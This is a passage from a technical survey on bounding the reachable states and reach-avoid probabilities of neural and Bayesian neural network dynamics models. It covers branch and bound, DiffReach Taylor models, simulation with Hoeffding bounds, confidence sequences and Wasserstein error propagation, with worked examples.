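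The recursion gives the wrong answer if the weights stay fixed, because the same weights appear in several layers. For the system that multiplies its state by 0.9 or 1.1, the ten-step mean is 1.00 if the weights are redrawn at each step and 1.47 if they are drawn once. Tight limits around 1.00 would therefore exclude the correct mean for fixed weights. Adams and colleagues suggest handling dependence between layers by dividing up the space of weights, which brings back the problem of high dimensions.

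A sound bound on the mean state may still be of little use for judging safety. If half of the trajectories pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean path goes through the obstacle even though every trajectory is safe. The mean path can also run safely down the middle of a corridor when half of the trajectories hit the left wall and the other half hit the right wall.

BNN-DP may be better used to bound the mean of a different quantity. Its recursion over layers allows functions other than the identity at the output, including one that equals 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere, whose mean is the probability of ending in the goal. For a reach-avoid problem, the natural choice is the lower bound K from the next time step, which has one value for each cell. The recursion over time would stay as it is in the point-mass experiments, and the recursion over layers would replace the weight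 boxes within each step. This would remove the loss of posterior mass and, if the noise entered as a random bias, the noise cut-off. It is uncertain how much computation this would take, because K jumps between cells and so needs many linear pieces.

### Splitting until the answer is clear

Branch and bound tightens bounds by dividing a problem into parts. Many verifiers use it for ordinary networks because linear bounds alone can be too loose to prove a property (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) applies it to networks with fixed weights and random inputs.

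Their algorithm starts with one box that contains every possible input. If interval or linear propagation proves every input in a box safe, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound; if it proves every input unsafe, the algorithm subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It then splits the undecided boxes, starting with the most probable, and repeats the test. The bounds are sound no matter when the algorithm stops, and under mild conditions they converge to the true probability. On an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one.

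The network with two weights shows how this approach could work for a BNN, with the weights in place of the random inputs. Splitting both weights at 0 gives four quarters. The three in which at least one weight is negative are safe and have a total probability of 0.75. Splitting the remaining quarter at 1 gives a safe square with probability 0.117 and an unsafe region, where both weights exceed 1, with probability 0.025. P_safe is therefore between 0.867 and 0.975 after dividing the plane into just seven boxes.

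Boetius and colleagues exclude BNNs because these networks usually have far more weights than inputs. With 554 weights, splitting each weight's interval once would produce more than 10¹⁶⁶ boxes. PIE avoids this by searching only around sampled weights, but it cannot divide the undecided remainder efficiently.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on hidden units instead. One branch assumes that a ReLU unit's input is negative and the other that it is not, so the unit is linear in both. Linear bounds then reduce each branch to linear inequalities in the random input, and the probability that these hold gives the branch's lower and upper bounds. The table gives the share of problems each method settled within two minutes when the required probability was 0.95.

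| Test | Number of inputs | Splitting inputs | Splitting units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Control tasks | 2 to 5 | 92% | 100% |
| Text classification | 30 | 42% | 99% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 units | 784 | 23% | 100% |

Splitting units was clearly better with many inputs, but the results with few inputs were mixed. Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities by sampling, so their certificates have a small chance of error, below one in ten thousand for nearly all problems.

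Splitting units might suit a BNN better than splitting weights, although neither paper tests this. A network with hundreds of weights may have only 50 hidden units. From a known state, the input to each unit in the first hidden layer is linear in the Gaussian weights, as the method requires. In later layers, uncertain weights multiply uncertain values, so each branch would also need linear bounds on those products.

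Both methods could apply more directly to an HMC posterior with one draw per trajectory, because each sampled network has fixed weights and only the noise, and perhaps the starting state, is random. Splitting the inputs may be enough for one step with four state variables, but 50 steps would involve 200 noise variables and, if the dynamics model has 50 hidden units, 2,500 hidden units for each sampled network.

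## Pushing objects and flying a quadrotor: keeping linear dependence between steps

When forward propagation draws a new box after every step, it discards the relations between the state variables, and a tighter one-step bound cannot recover them. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, which Keyi Shen and Glen Chou presented at a robotics conference in July 2026, describes DiffReach, a tool that keeps the linear part of these relations over the whole horizon. DiffReach handles networks with fixed weights, so it would have to be extended to bound a BNN.

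### A linear function and a remainder box

DiffReach describes the set of possible states at each step by

x = c + Az + r

Here z lists the uncertain starting values, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The entries of c and A are known numbers, and r can lie anywhere in a small box called the remainder. This is a simple Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that contains the polynomial's error.

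The cart's starting position, between 0.9 and 1.1, can be written as 1.0 + 0.1z₁, and its starting velocity, between 0.1 and 0.3, as 0.2 + 0.1z₂, where z₁ and z₂ each lie between −1 and 1. For these states, the small network that predicts the next position reduces to position plus half the velocity, so the next position is 1.1 + 0.1z₁ + 0.05z₂. This gives the exact range of 0.95 to 1.25, while IBP gave 0.9 to 1.3. The formula also shows how the next position depends on the starting velocity, which later steps can use.

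A polynomial of higher degree would follow curved sets more closely but has many more terms. With 72 state variables, A has about 5,000 entries, while a full set of quadratic terms would need nearly 200,000. For systems in continuous time, Shen and Chou add only the product of time and each starting value, which roughly doubles the storage.

### One step through a network

To pass such a set through a network, DiffReach uses CROWN, the form of LBP mentioned earlier. CROWN normally returns a lower and an upper linear function with different slopes. DiffReach requires the two slopes to be equal, so that the result is again one linear function plus an interval. For a ReLU whose input u lies between −1.2 and 2.4, for example, the lines (2/3)u and (2/3)u + 0.8 have the same slope and enclose the function, so

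ReLU(u) = (2/3)u + 0.4 ± 0.4

The shared slope can loosen the bound, because the lower line could otherwise have any slope from 0 to 1.

Consider a model with one state variable that predicts x − 0.5 ReLU(x), which halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged. The starting state lies between −1.2 and 2.4, so x = 0.6 + 1.8z. The first prediction takes two calculations:

1. Bound the network with a shared slope. The next state is (2/3)x − 0.2 ± 0.2.
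2. Substitute the earlier linear function for x. The next state is 0.2 + 1.2z ± 0.2.

For the second prediction, CROWN treats both uncertain parts of the network's input, z and the remainder r, as inputs. The state lies between −1.2 and 1.6, and the shared-slope bound over this range is 0.714x − 0.171 ± 0.171. After substitution, the linear part is −0.029 + 0.857z. The old remainder shrinks from 0.2 to 0.143 and the ReLU adds 0.171, so the new remainder is 0.314.

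| Step | Exact range | Linear function and remainder | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.2 to 2.4 | −1.2 to 2.4 | −1.2 to 2.4 |
| 1 | −1.2 to 1.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 | −2.4 to 2.4 |
| 2 | −1.2 to 0.6 | −1.2 to 1.14 | −3.6 to 2.4 |

IBP's range grows because it treats x and ReLU(x) as unrelated.

The published proof that this step is sound gives the lower and upper functions the same slope and the same constant, which would leave no gap between the two lines. This is presumably a slip, since the main text includes the gap in the remainder.

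### Only the remainder can grow without cause

The shrinking rotation has no activation function, so its remainder is zero at every step, and each step multiplies A by W. After 20 steps, A is −0.12 times the identity matrix. The radius is therefore 0.12, which is exact, whereas IBP gave 124. The wrapping effect doesn't arise because A can represent a set at any angle.

The remainder is still an ordinary box, and the wrapping effect does apply to it. Suppose each step of the rotation also adds an approximation error of up to δ in each variable. The remainder's radius then follows

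r(k+1) = |W| r(k) + δ

and grows by a factor of 1.27 per step in addition to the new error. With δ = 0.001, it reaches 0.45 after 20 steps, although errors of that size could move the true state by at most 0.011. In a nonlinear network, a large remainder also widens the range over which CROWN has to enclose the activation functions, which increases δ at the next step. The method therefore works well for as long as the remainder stays small.

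Shen and Chou reduce this growth in their continuous-time algorithm by keeping a short record of recent remainders in symbolic form. Their discrete-time algorithm doesn't keep this record.

### Differential equations and neural controllers

DiffReach also handles systems described by differential equations. Over a short time interval, it constructs a polynomial that approximates the solution, guesses a remainder and substitutes both into the integral form of the equation. If the resulting remainder lies inside the guess, the guess is sound. In one example, the equation is x′ = −x, the starting value x₀ is between 0.9 and 1.1, and the interval is 0.1 seconds. The polynomial is x₀(1 − t) and the guessed remainder runs from −0.01 to 0.01. Substituting them gives a remainder between −0.001 and 0.0065, which lies inside the guess, so the guess is sound and can be tightened. If it didn't, the algorithm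 would try a larger guess.

With a neural controller, DiffReach alternates between the two methods. It uses CROWN to express the controller's output as a linear function of z plus a remainder, then integrates the differential equation with that output held constant until the next control step. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN, such as POLAR and CROWN-Reach, typically passed only intervals between the two, which lost the linear dependence at every control step.

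### Tightness and speed

Shen and Chou first compared DiffReach with CROWN applied to all time steps at once, as if they were one deep network. The dynamics model had three hidden layers of 96 units and random, untrained weights. They propagated 128 random starting boxes over ten steps. CROWN gave slightly tighter sets because it bounds the steps jointly, but DiffReach was about 100 times as fast.

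The continuous-time experiment compared DiffReach with immrax, a tool based on interval propagation, on the physical equations of a quadrotor. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger, and in up to 95% of cases numerical overflow made them infinite. Splitting each starting box into 64 pieces did not solve the problem.

Splitting helped DiffReach more. In one comparison, splitting into eight pieces reduced the volume of the sets from 91.9 to 27.6. The run time rose only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds because a graphics processor handles the pieces in parallel. Twenty rounds of refinement by gradient descent reduced the volume to 18.2 but took 108 milliseconds.

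The largest test was a swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables, in which a spring-like force pulls each quadrotor towards the centre of the swarm. The starting positions and velocities were uncertain by 0.05, and the horizon was 100 steps of 0.02 seconds. On average, the position intervals were 1.37 times as wide as the ranges covered by 100,000 simulated trajectories. Simulations can miss extreme states, so the intervals may exceed the true ranges by less than this. Calculating the intervals took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 for a single quadrotor with 12 variables.

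A planar arm with ten joints and 40 state variables was harder. The table shows how far the tip of the arm could vary in each direction after small changes to the joint velocities, again over 100 steps.

| Method | Width in x | Width in y | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 simulations | 0.48 | 0.63 | 1.09 s |
| DiffReach, no splitting | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.05 s |
| DiffReach, 64 pieces | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.12 s |
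| DiffReach, 512 pieces | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.39 s |

Even with 512 pieces, the widths were about one and a half times those from simulation. There are 40 state variables, and 512 pieces are enough to halve the ranges of only nine.

These two tests show that the method can handle many state variables, but they appear to use equations from physics instead of learned models. The neural dynamics models in the other experiments are much smaller, with five state variables for pushing and three for planning quadrotor flights.

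### Training a model for small sets

DiffReach's calculations are differentiable, so the size of the sets can be part of the training loss. Shen and Chou train a dynamics model to minimise

prediction error + λ log(1 + V)

where V is the sum of the widths of all state intervals over all steps, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The prediction error comes from feeding the model's output back to it over many steps. Early in training, the sets can be so large that the loss becomes unstable, so the horizon starts at one step and gradually lengthens, while the starting box shrinks to its final size.

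The pushing task tests this on a system that is hard to describe with equations. A robot moves a cylinder to push a T-shaped block to a goal. The state is the block's position and angle and the cylinder's position, and the training data come from a simulator. For the quadrotor, Shen and Chou trained a small planning model and a neural controller on data from the physical equations.

On 1,000 random starting boxes, the new training method produced much smaller sets than ordinary training, with only slightly worse prediction and tracking. The experiments of Brunzema and colleagues left open whether training on many-step predictions is enough to make a model easy to bound. If the ordinary models here were also trained that way, this result suggests that it is not.

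Like the robust likelihood of Wicker and colleagues, the penalty on set size could favour a model that reacts too weakly to its starting state, but the many-step prediction error discourages this. As a further check, Shen and Chou ran 64 sampled states from each starting box through the true dynamics. The newly trained models' sets were much closer in size to the spread of these trajectories than the ordinary models' sets were.

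They also extended the quadrotor tests to five times the original horizon. The table gives the median set volume as a multiple of the volume from dense sampling.

| Horizon | Dynamics model | Controller | Controller, 8 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.32 | 1.86 | 1.92 |
| 2× | 1.32 | 2.16 | 2.98 |
| 3× | 1.88 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 4× | 1.89 | 3.87 | 3.04 |
| 5× | 1.89 | 18.62 | 6.24 |

The dynamics model has three state variables, so a volume ratio of 1.89 means that each interval is only about 24% too wide. This is far from the exponential growth of plain boxes, but the model is small and its training favoured tight bounds. The controller's medians leave out every run with an infinite set (42% of runs without splitting and 24% with it), so its results are worse than they look. Because the medians with and without splitting exclude different runs, splitting sometimes appears to make the sets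 larger.

### Planning with the sets

The planner uses model predictive control. It tries many random action sequences, and DiffReach computes the sets for all of them in parallel. The planner scores each sequence on progress towards the goal and penalizes it if its sets touch an obstacle or grow too large. Since the penalty is only part of the score, the planner could still choose a sequence whose sets touch an obstacle, but this would be detectable from the sets.

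Shen and Chou tested three combinations under disturbances of different sizes: their planner with their specially trained models, an ordinary planner with the same models, and an ordinary planner with ordinary models. All three performed similarly when disturbances were small or absent. Under large disturbances, their planner with the specially trained models succeeded most often, and the ordinary planner with ordinary models did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failed run, the ordinary planner put the cylinder so close to the block that an accidental touch pushed the block off course. They didn't test their planner with ordinary models, so we can't tell how much the sets would help without the special training.

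They also ran the pushing task on a real Kuka robot arm. The planner updated about ten times per second, or about five with gradient refinement, so the method is fast enough for a real robot. They report no success rate for these runs.

The guarantees cover the learned model, a range of starting states and bounded disturbances. Shen and Chou suggest adding a separately calibrated bound on the model's error. They say that long horizons and systems with many contacts between objects remain difficult.

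### What a weight box would add

In a BNN, the weights are also uncertain, and they multiply uncertain states. A linear function cannot represent these products exactly, so the simplest solution is to put them in the remainder. For the shrinking rotation with weights that vary by 0.02, starting from the square, this gives a radius of 26 after 20 steps. IBP gives 231, while no true state is further than 0.41 from zero. The bound holds even if the weights are redrawn at every step.

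If the weights are drawn once, each can have its own symbol, a variable between −1 and 1 that keeps the same value at every step. DiffReach does something similar with a controller's output, which it adds to the state as a variable that stays constant between control steps. If the rotation starts at exactly (1, 0), the state after one step is linear in the four weight symbols. Carrying these linear terms through all 20 steps and putting products of symbols in the remainder gives a radius of 1.4, compared with 11 for IBP. Only 0.08 of the 1.4 comes from the linear terms, and the rest comes from the products.

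The linear terms don't help for the starting square. Every weight symbol is multiplied by a starting value that is also between −1 and 1, and no linear function encloses such a product more tightly than the constant limits −1 and 1. McCormick's inequalities are no tighter if their slopes have to match.

Keeping the exact products solves this problem, but the number of products can grow quickly. With 1,000 weights, there are about 500,000 possible products of two weight symbols and 167 million of three, and each further time step can raise the degree.

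*Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) keeps such products across time steps, but for linear systems with few uncertain parameters. It represents sets as polynomials in symbols between −1 and 1. A constant parameter keeps the same symbol throughout, while one that can change gets a new symbol at each step, which corresponds to redrawing the weights.

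Huang and colleagues tested their method on a car that travels at 10 metres per second and turns at an unknown constant rate, up to a quarter turn per second in either direction. The car's possible positions after two seconds form a curved set. Their method followed the curve closely and took 0.25 seconds, while an earlier method took 0.18 seconds and gave a much larger convex set. When the turning rate could change over time, their method took 4 seconds to compute a one-second horizon, compared with 0.07 seconds for the earlier method, and its result was tighter in most places. For a platoon of four vehicles with nine state variables and constant parameters, the new method was faster (9 seconds instead of 15) and tighter. To limit the number of terms, Huang and colleagues enclose some of them in simpler sets. Finding the exact range of the remaining polynomial can still be slow, and a standard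 method took about two hours to plot one set for the car.

Neural networks make the products harder to manage. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, Meyer (2023) carried every weight as a symbol through a single pass of a ReLU network with 20 units per layer. Meyer compared this symbolic method with the paper's main one, which bounds how strongly the output can respond to each input and weight, then evaluates the network at opposite corners of the combined box of inputs and weights. With two layers, the symbolic method took 368 seconds and gave an average output width of 263, compared with 0.25 seconds and 201 for the corner method. With three layers, the symbolic method ran out of memory. The corner method needs little memory, but its width grew about tenfold with each added layer, reaching 21,796 with four. Meyer used wide random intervals for the weights,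 so a narrow posterior should give less growth.

A more practical approach may be to keep only linear terms but apply CROWN to all time steps together. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) extended CROWN so that it can treat a network's weights as uncertain inputs. The algorithm works backwards from the output and adds up the coefficients from every place a weight is used. In a dynamics model unrolled over 20 steps, each weight would therefore have one symbol, with 20 contributions to its coefficient, as is required when the weights are drawn once and reused at every step.

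Xu and colleagues bounded the training loss of a small image classifier over all weights within a given distance of the trained ones. The classifier had about 55,000 weights and biases, so the number of linear terms need not be an obstacle. But each image required only one pass through the network, and products of uncertain quantities would still loosen the bounds over many steps. None of these methods has propagated a weight box through repeated predictions of a neural dynamics model while keeping one symbol per weight.

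## Simulated trajectories and approximate distributions instead of boxes

Weights that are uncertain but constant are difficult for all the set-based methods but easy to simulate. The engineer draws a weight vector from the posterior, runs the model to the horizon with fresh noise at every step, and records whether the trajectory reached the goal safely. The share of successes over many runs, each with a new weight vector, estimates the reach-avoid probability. For the model with redrawn weights, the engineer draws a new vector at every step. A second group of methods replaces the distribution of states with a simpler one, in some cases with a proven bound on the distance between the two.

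### Counting successes

Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of the estimate. If p is the true probability and p̂ is the share of successes among n independent trajectories, then

P(|p̂ − p| > θ) ≤ 2e^(−2nθ²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to a permitted failure rate γ gives the number of trajectories:

n = ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

Limiting the error to at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes 38,005 trajectories. Halving the error takes four times as many, but raising the confidence to 99.9999% takes fewer than twice as many.

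The formula doesn't contain the number of state variables, the number of weights or the horizon, because each trajectory contributes only a yes or a no. A longer horizon lengthens each trajectory but doesn't loosen the bound. For the point mass, 38,005 trajectories of 50 steps need 1.9 million passes through the network. If the certification used one cell per table entry, it needed about 770 million interval propagations, but it covered every cell.

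*Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) used this formula to test BNNs that steer a simulated car from camera images. On a roundabout, the estimated probability of staying within the safety boundaries was 0.77 with an HMC posterior and 0.91 with VI, each with an error margin of 0.05. A third controller used dropout, which randomly switches off units to imitate a posterior. The estimate for this controller was 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included. The formula doesn't require a Markov process, so it also applies when the weights stay fixed.

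Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds when the true probability is close to 0 or 1. The simulations that Wicker and colleagues compared with their certified bounds used 100 trajectories each. If all 100 succeed, the one-sided inequality shows with 99.9% confidence that the true probability is above 0.81, while an exact calculation shows that it is above 0.93. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) uses a bound that needs fewer samples in such cases. For an error of 0.075 and a failure rate of 0.075, it required at most 181 samples when the probability was clearly above 0.9, compared with 292 for the standard formula.

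### One starting state or a random one

The estimate applies to the starting state used in the simulations, or to an average over the distribution of starting states, but not to every state in a set. Suppose the starting states are drawn uniformly from a square, and the system always fails from a region covering one hundred-thousandth of the area. There is a 68% chance that none of the 38,005 trajectories starts in that region. The estimate would still be correct, because the region barely changes the average probability of success, but a lower bound on that probability for every state in the square would have to be zero.

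Simulating from one point in each of the point mass's 30,625 cells would not solve this problem, because the other points in each cell would remain untested. It would also take a lot of computation, because each point would need about 90,000 trajectories to give 99.9% confidence that every estimate is within 0.01.

*Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) gives a related guarantee for a single future run, based on the scores of a set of test runs. With 999 test runs, the score of a new run is no higher than the 990th smallest test score with probability at least 0.99. The engineer doesn't need to know the distribution of starting states or disturbances, but the new run has to come from the same distribution as the test runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover an adversary who chooses the starting state.

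The confidence level also differs in meaning from a certified probability. At 99.9% confidence, about one in a thousand repetitions of the whole procedure may give an estimate with too large an error. If an engineer compares 100 policies and keeps the best, the chance that at least one estimate has too large an error could reach 10%. Keeping that chance at 0.1% would take about 61,000 trajectories per policy.

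### Stopping when the answer is clear

An engineer may only need to know whether the probability of success exceeds 0.95. If nearly every trajectory succeeds, far fewer than 38,005 trajectories are enough. But checking an ordinary confidence interval after every trajectory and stopping when the result looks favourable raises the error rate above the stated one, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true probability.

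*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) solves this problem with confidence sequences, which are intervals that, with a stated probability, contain the true value at every sample size simultaneously. The engineer can therefore stop sampling at any time. The paper gives three stopping rules for classifiers. Sampling can stop when the most likely class is certain, when every class probability is known to within a chosen error, or when it is clear whether any class probability reaches a threshold.

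Their intervals are based on the mathematics of betting. Suppose a gambler bets on each trajectory's success, at odds that would be fair if the probability of success were exactly 0.95. If the true probability is 0.95 or less, the gambler has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever multiplying the initial money by 1,000. If the gambler does reach that multiple, the engineer can conclude with 99.9% confidence that the probability is higher than 0.95. A gambler who stakes everything each time reaches it after 135 successes in a row, but loses all the money at the first failure. A gambler who stakes half the money each time needs 266 successes, plus about 27 more for every failure.

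Applying the threshold rule to trajectories is an inference, since Denoodt and Hess tested only the rule for the most likely class. On 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, with a limit of 200 samples each, their method used 48.6 samples on average, and its answers agreed with a 1,000-sample reference in 99.8% of cases. With a fixed sample size, the same agreement required 136 samples per image and more than twice the time. The rule reached no decision within the limit for about 10% of the images. Trajectories would behave similarly, since it would take a very large number of runs to distinguish a policy's true success probability of 0.951 from the threshold of 0.95.

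### Approximating the distribution without an error bound

Adams and Venturi (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models*, also draw the weights once per trajectory, but describe the state by a mean and a covariance instead of individual samples. At each step, they linearise the network in both the state and the weights, and track the covariance between the two because the same weights influence every state after the first.

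The coasting cart's velocity is multiplied at each step by a weight with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. After ten steps from a velocity of 1, the linearised model gives a standard deviation of 0.39, but only 0.12 if the covariance between state and weight is ignored.

Adams and Venturi tested the method on the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables. A single Gaussian became unstable after about 200 steps. They then used 1,000 particles, each with its own small Gaussian. Every 20 steps, they drew new particles from these Gaussians and reset the covariances to zero. The particles closely matched the mean and covariance of 3,000 simulated trajectories over 500 steps. However, each reset loses the link between a particle's state and its weights, as in the algorithm of Gal and colleagues. Resetting at every step could substantially underestimate the variance.

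They also applied it to a chaotic system with 200 variables and a network with about 300,000 weights and biases. With 100 particles, the covariances between states and weights alone took up 48 gigabytes, and 500 steps took 13 hours. The method followed the mean accurately and captured the early growth of the variance. But it has no proven error bound, so it is less useful for certifying a probability than the simulation it was compared with.

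### Distance between distributions

To prove an error bound, one needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Wasserstein distance treats each distribution as a pile of sand and asks how far the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. A transport plan pairs states x from the first distribution with states y from the second. The 2-Wasserstein distance is

W₂(P, Q) = √( smallest average of ‖x − y‖² over all transport plans )

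If half of the probability has to move by 2 and the rest can stay where it is, the distance is √(0.5 × 4), or about 1.41.

The means of the two distributions differ by at most W₂. A small W₂ also limits errors in probabilities, but only with a safety margin δ, because the best transport plan moves at most (W₂/δ)² of the probability further than δ. Suppose W₂ is 0.1 and the approximate distribution puts 97% of its probability at least 0.5 away from every obstacle. At most 4% of the probability moves more than 0.5, so the true state avoids the obstacles at that step with at least 93% probability.

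For a whole trajectory, the engineer has to add up the failure probabilities at each step. If each of 20 steps leaves 2% unaccounted for, the guaranteed probability falls to 0.6. With the 7% in this example, it would fall to zero.

### How the error passes through a step

*Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance* (Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues, 2025) replaces the state distribution with a finite number of points. The method divides the space into regions and moves all the probability in each region to one point. The average squared distance moved gives the error of this replacement, which the method keeps below a chosen ε. The model can then map each point to its next state exactly.

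Let θ(k) be the bound on the distance between the true and approximate distributions at step k. Replacing the approximate distribution by points raises it to at most θ(k) + ε. Now suppose the model has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that it never maps two states to next states more than L times as far apart. Every pair in the transport plan then ends at most L times as far apart as it started, so

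θ(k+1) = L(θ(k) + ε)

is a valid bound for the next step. Adding the same noise to both states in a pair doesn't change the distance between them.

If L is below 1, the bound approaches the equation's fixed point, Lε/(1 − L). If L is above 1, the bound keeps growing because each step multiplies the earlier errors by L. The table is for a known starting distribution and ε = 0.05.

| Step | L = 0.8 | L = 1.25 |
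|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.08 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 21.4 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 17,516 |

For the shrinking rotation, L is 0.9 because rotation preserves the distances between states and the shrinking multiplies them by 0.9. The bound therefore settles at 9ε, whereas plain boxes grow without limit. But L can exceed 1 even in a stable system. The digital filter that Revol analysed has a spectral radius of 0.95, yet some differences between states grow by a factor of more than 1.5 in one step, so the bound would grow without limit there too.

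### A refined bound for steep functions

A single Lipschitz constant describes the steepest part of the model, which the system may rarely visit. Figueiredo and colleagues therefore use two numbers, α_j and β_j, for each point c_j, such that

‖f(x) − f(c_j)‖² ≤ α_j‖x − c_j‖² + β_j

for every state x. If π_j is the probability that moves to c_j, the new bound is

θ(k+1) = √( α_max (θ(k) + ε)² + Σ π_j β_j )

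where α_max is the largest α_j. Setting α_j to L² and β_j to zero gives the plain bound. If the model's outputs are bounded, another choice is to set α_j to zero and β_j to the largest possible squared distance between f(x) and f(c_j). This removes the dependence on θ(k) at that point. It costs little where π_j is small, so the algorithm makes this change first at the steepest points and continues for as long as the bound falls. It computes the coefficients with linear bound propagation, so the method still relies on the same tools as boxes do.

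The three test systems are a single sigmoid layer with three state variables and hand-chosen weights, a linear model of four connected water tanks, and Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley. Figueiredo and colleagues estimated the actual error from 500,000 samples.

| System | Step | Estimated error | Plain bound | Refined bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
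| Sigmoid layer | 1 | 0.012 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| Sigmoid layer | 10 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.160 |
| Sigmoid layer | 50 | 0.010 | 0.356 | 0.160 |
| Quadruple tank | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| Quadruple tank | 10 | 0.077 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| Quadruple tank | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Mountain Car | 10 | 0.076 | 99.0 | 3.00 |
| Mountain Car | 50 | 0.068 | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.18 |

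The sigmoid layer and the tank model both contract, so their bounds settle. The plain and refined bounds are equal for the tanks because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. For Mountain Car, the plain bound soon doubles at every step, while the refined bound levels off because the model clips both state variables to between −0.5 and 1.2.

The refined bound has converged to 3.18, which is still too large to be of much use. Before noise, every state lies in a square with sides of about 1.7, so no two are more than about 2.4 apart. The approximation itself was much better than its guarantee. With 100 points, it showed that the distribution had split into two groups by step 10, which a single mean and covariance cannot represent.

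### Gaussian mixtures and a trained network

The discrete method has to divide the noise as well as the state. *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) avoids this when the noise is added to the next state. Its method maps the points through the model, then places a copy of the Gaussian noise distribution around each result. The approximate distribution is therefore a mixture of Gaussians, which the method divides into points again at the next step.

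Their method also allows the starting and noise distributions to be uncertain. It covers every starting distribution within a distance θ_x of a known one and every noise distribution within θ_ω. The noise uncertainty enters again at each step, so for a contracting model the bound settles at no more than

(θ_ω + Lε) / (1 − L)

One test model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained to predict a pendulum's motion. The table gives the bound after 20 steps. The published settings list mixtures of up to ten components, but the figures match the paper's separate results for five.

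| θ_x | θ_ω | Quadruple tank | Neural pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.423 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.358 | 0.531 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.748 | 2.488 |

The effect of the initial uncertainty fades in the tanks, but some of it remains in the neural pendulum. The pendulum's bound kept growing slowly throughout the 20 steps. Adams and colleagues attribute this growth to the relaxation of the network, which overestimates its steepness. With ten components, using 1,000 points instead of 100 reduced the pendulum's bound only from 0.391 to 0.355.

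With a bound of 0.391, 15% of the probability could still lie more than 1 unit from where the mixture puts it. This is a weak guarantee for a pendulum whose starting distribution was centred at −2 and 0.8 in its two variables. For a different system, Adams and colleagues used the bounds to show that the mean state avoids all the obstacles before it reaches the goal. Because this result covers only the mean, individual trajectories may still hit obstacles.

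### Starting sets and uncertain weights

The methods answer different questions, so the size of a box cannot be compared directly with a Wasserstein bound or a confidence interval.

| Method | What it guarantees | Starting states | Uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward interval propagation | A range that contains every state at each step | Every state in a box | Every weight vector in a box |
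| Backward recursion over cells | A lower bound on the reach-avoid probability | Every state in each cell | The posterior, with weights redrawn at each step |
| Simulation | A probability within a chosen error, with a stated confidence | One state or one distribution | The posterior, with weights drawn once or redrawn |
| Wasserstein bounds | The distance to the true state distribution at each step | Every distribution within a given distance of a known one | None in the multi-step methods above |

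A Wasserstein bound can also cover a set of starting states. A known state is a distribution with all its probability at one point, so a ball around it includes every nearby starting state. In the rotation example, every state in the starting square is within 1.41 of the centre. After 20 steps this distance shrinks to 0.17, which is exactly how far the corners of the true set are from zero. For a general network, the result depends on how accurately the engineer can bound L.

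Uncertain weights are harder to include. The discrete method could in principle treat redrawn weights as noise, but it would then have to divide up a space with thousands of dimensions. *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues, 2024) provides a possible component, a method that approximates the output distribution of a BNN by a Gaussian mixture, one layer at a time, with a proven Wasserstein error that can be made arbitrarily small. The result applies to a finite set of inputs and a single pass through the network, and the computation increases with depth.

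These two results could be combined, since the discrete method represents the state by a finite set of points. The error would then pass from step to step through an average of L over the posterior instead of its worst value. If both states in each pair receive the same newly drawn weights, the factor is the square root of the average of L². For the coasting cart, this is √(0.9² + 0.1²), or 0.906. Because this is below 1, the error would settle even though some draws of the weight exceed 1, and the posterior would not need to be truncated. This is an inference from the formulas, and none of these papers has tested it on a BNN dynamics model.

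The argument fails if the weights are drawn once. As with the backward recursion, the method would then need a separate run for each weight vector in an HMC posterior.
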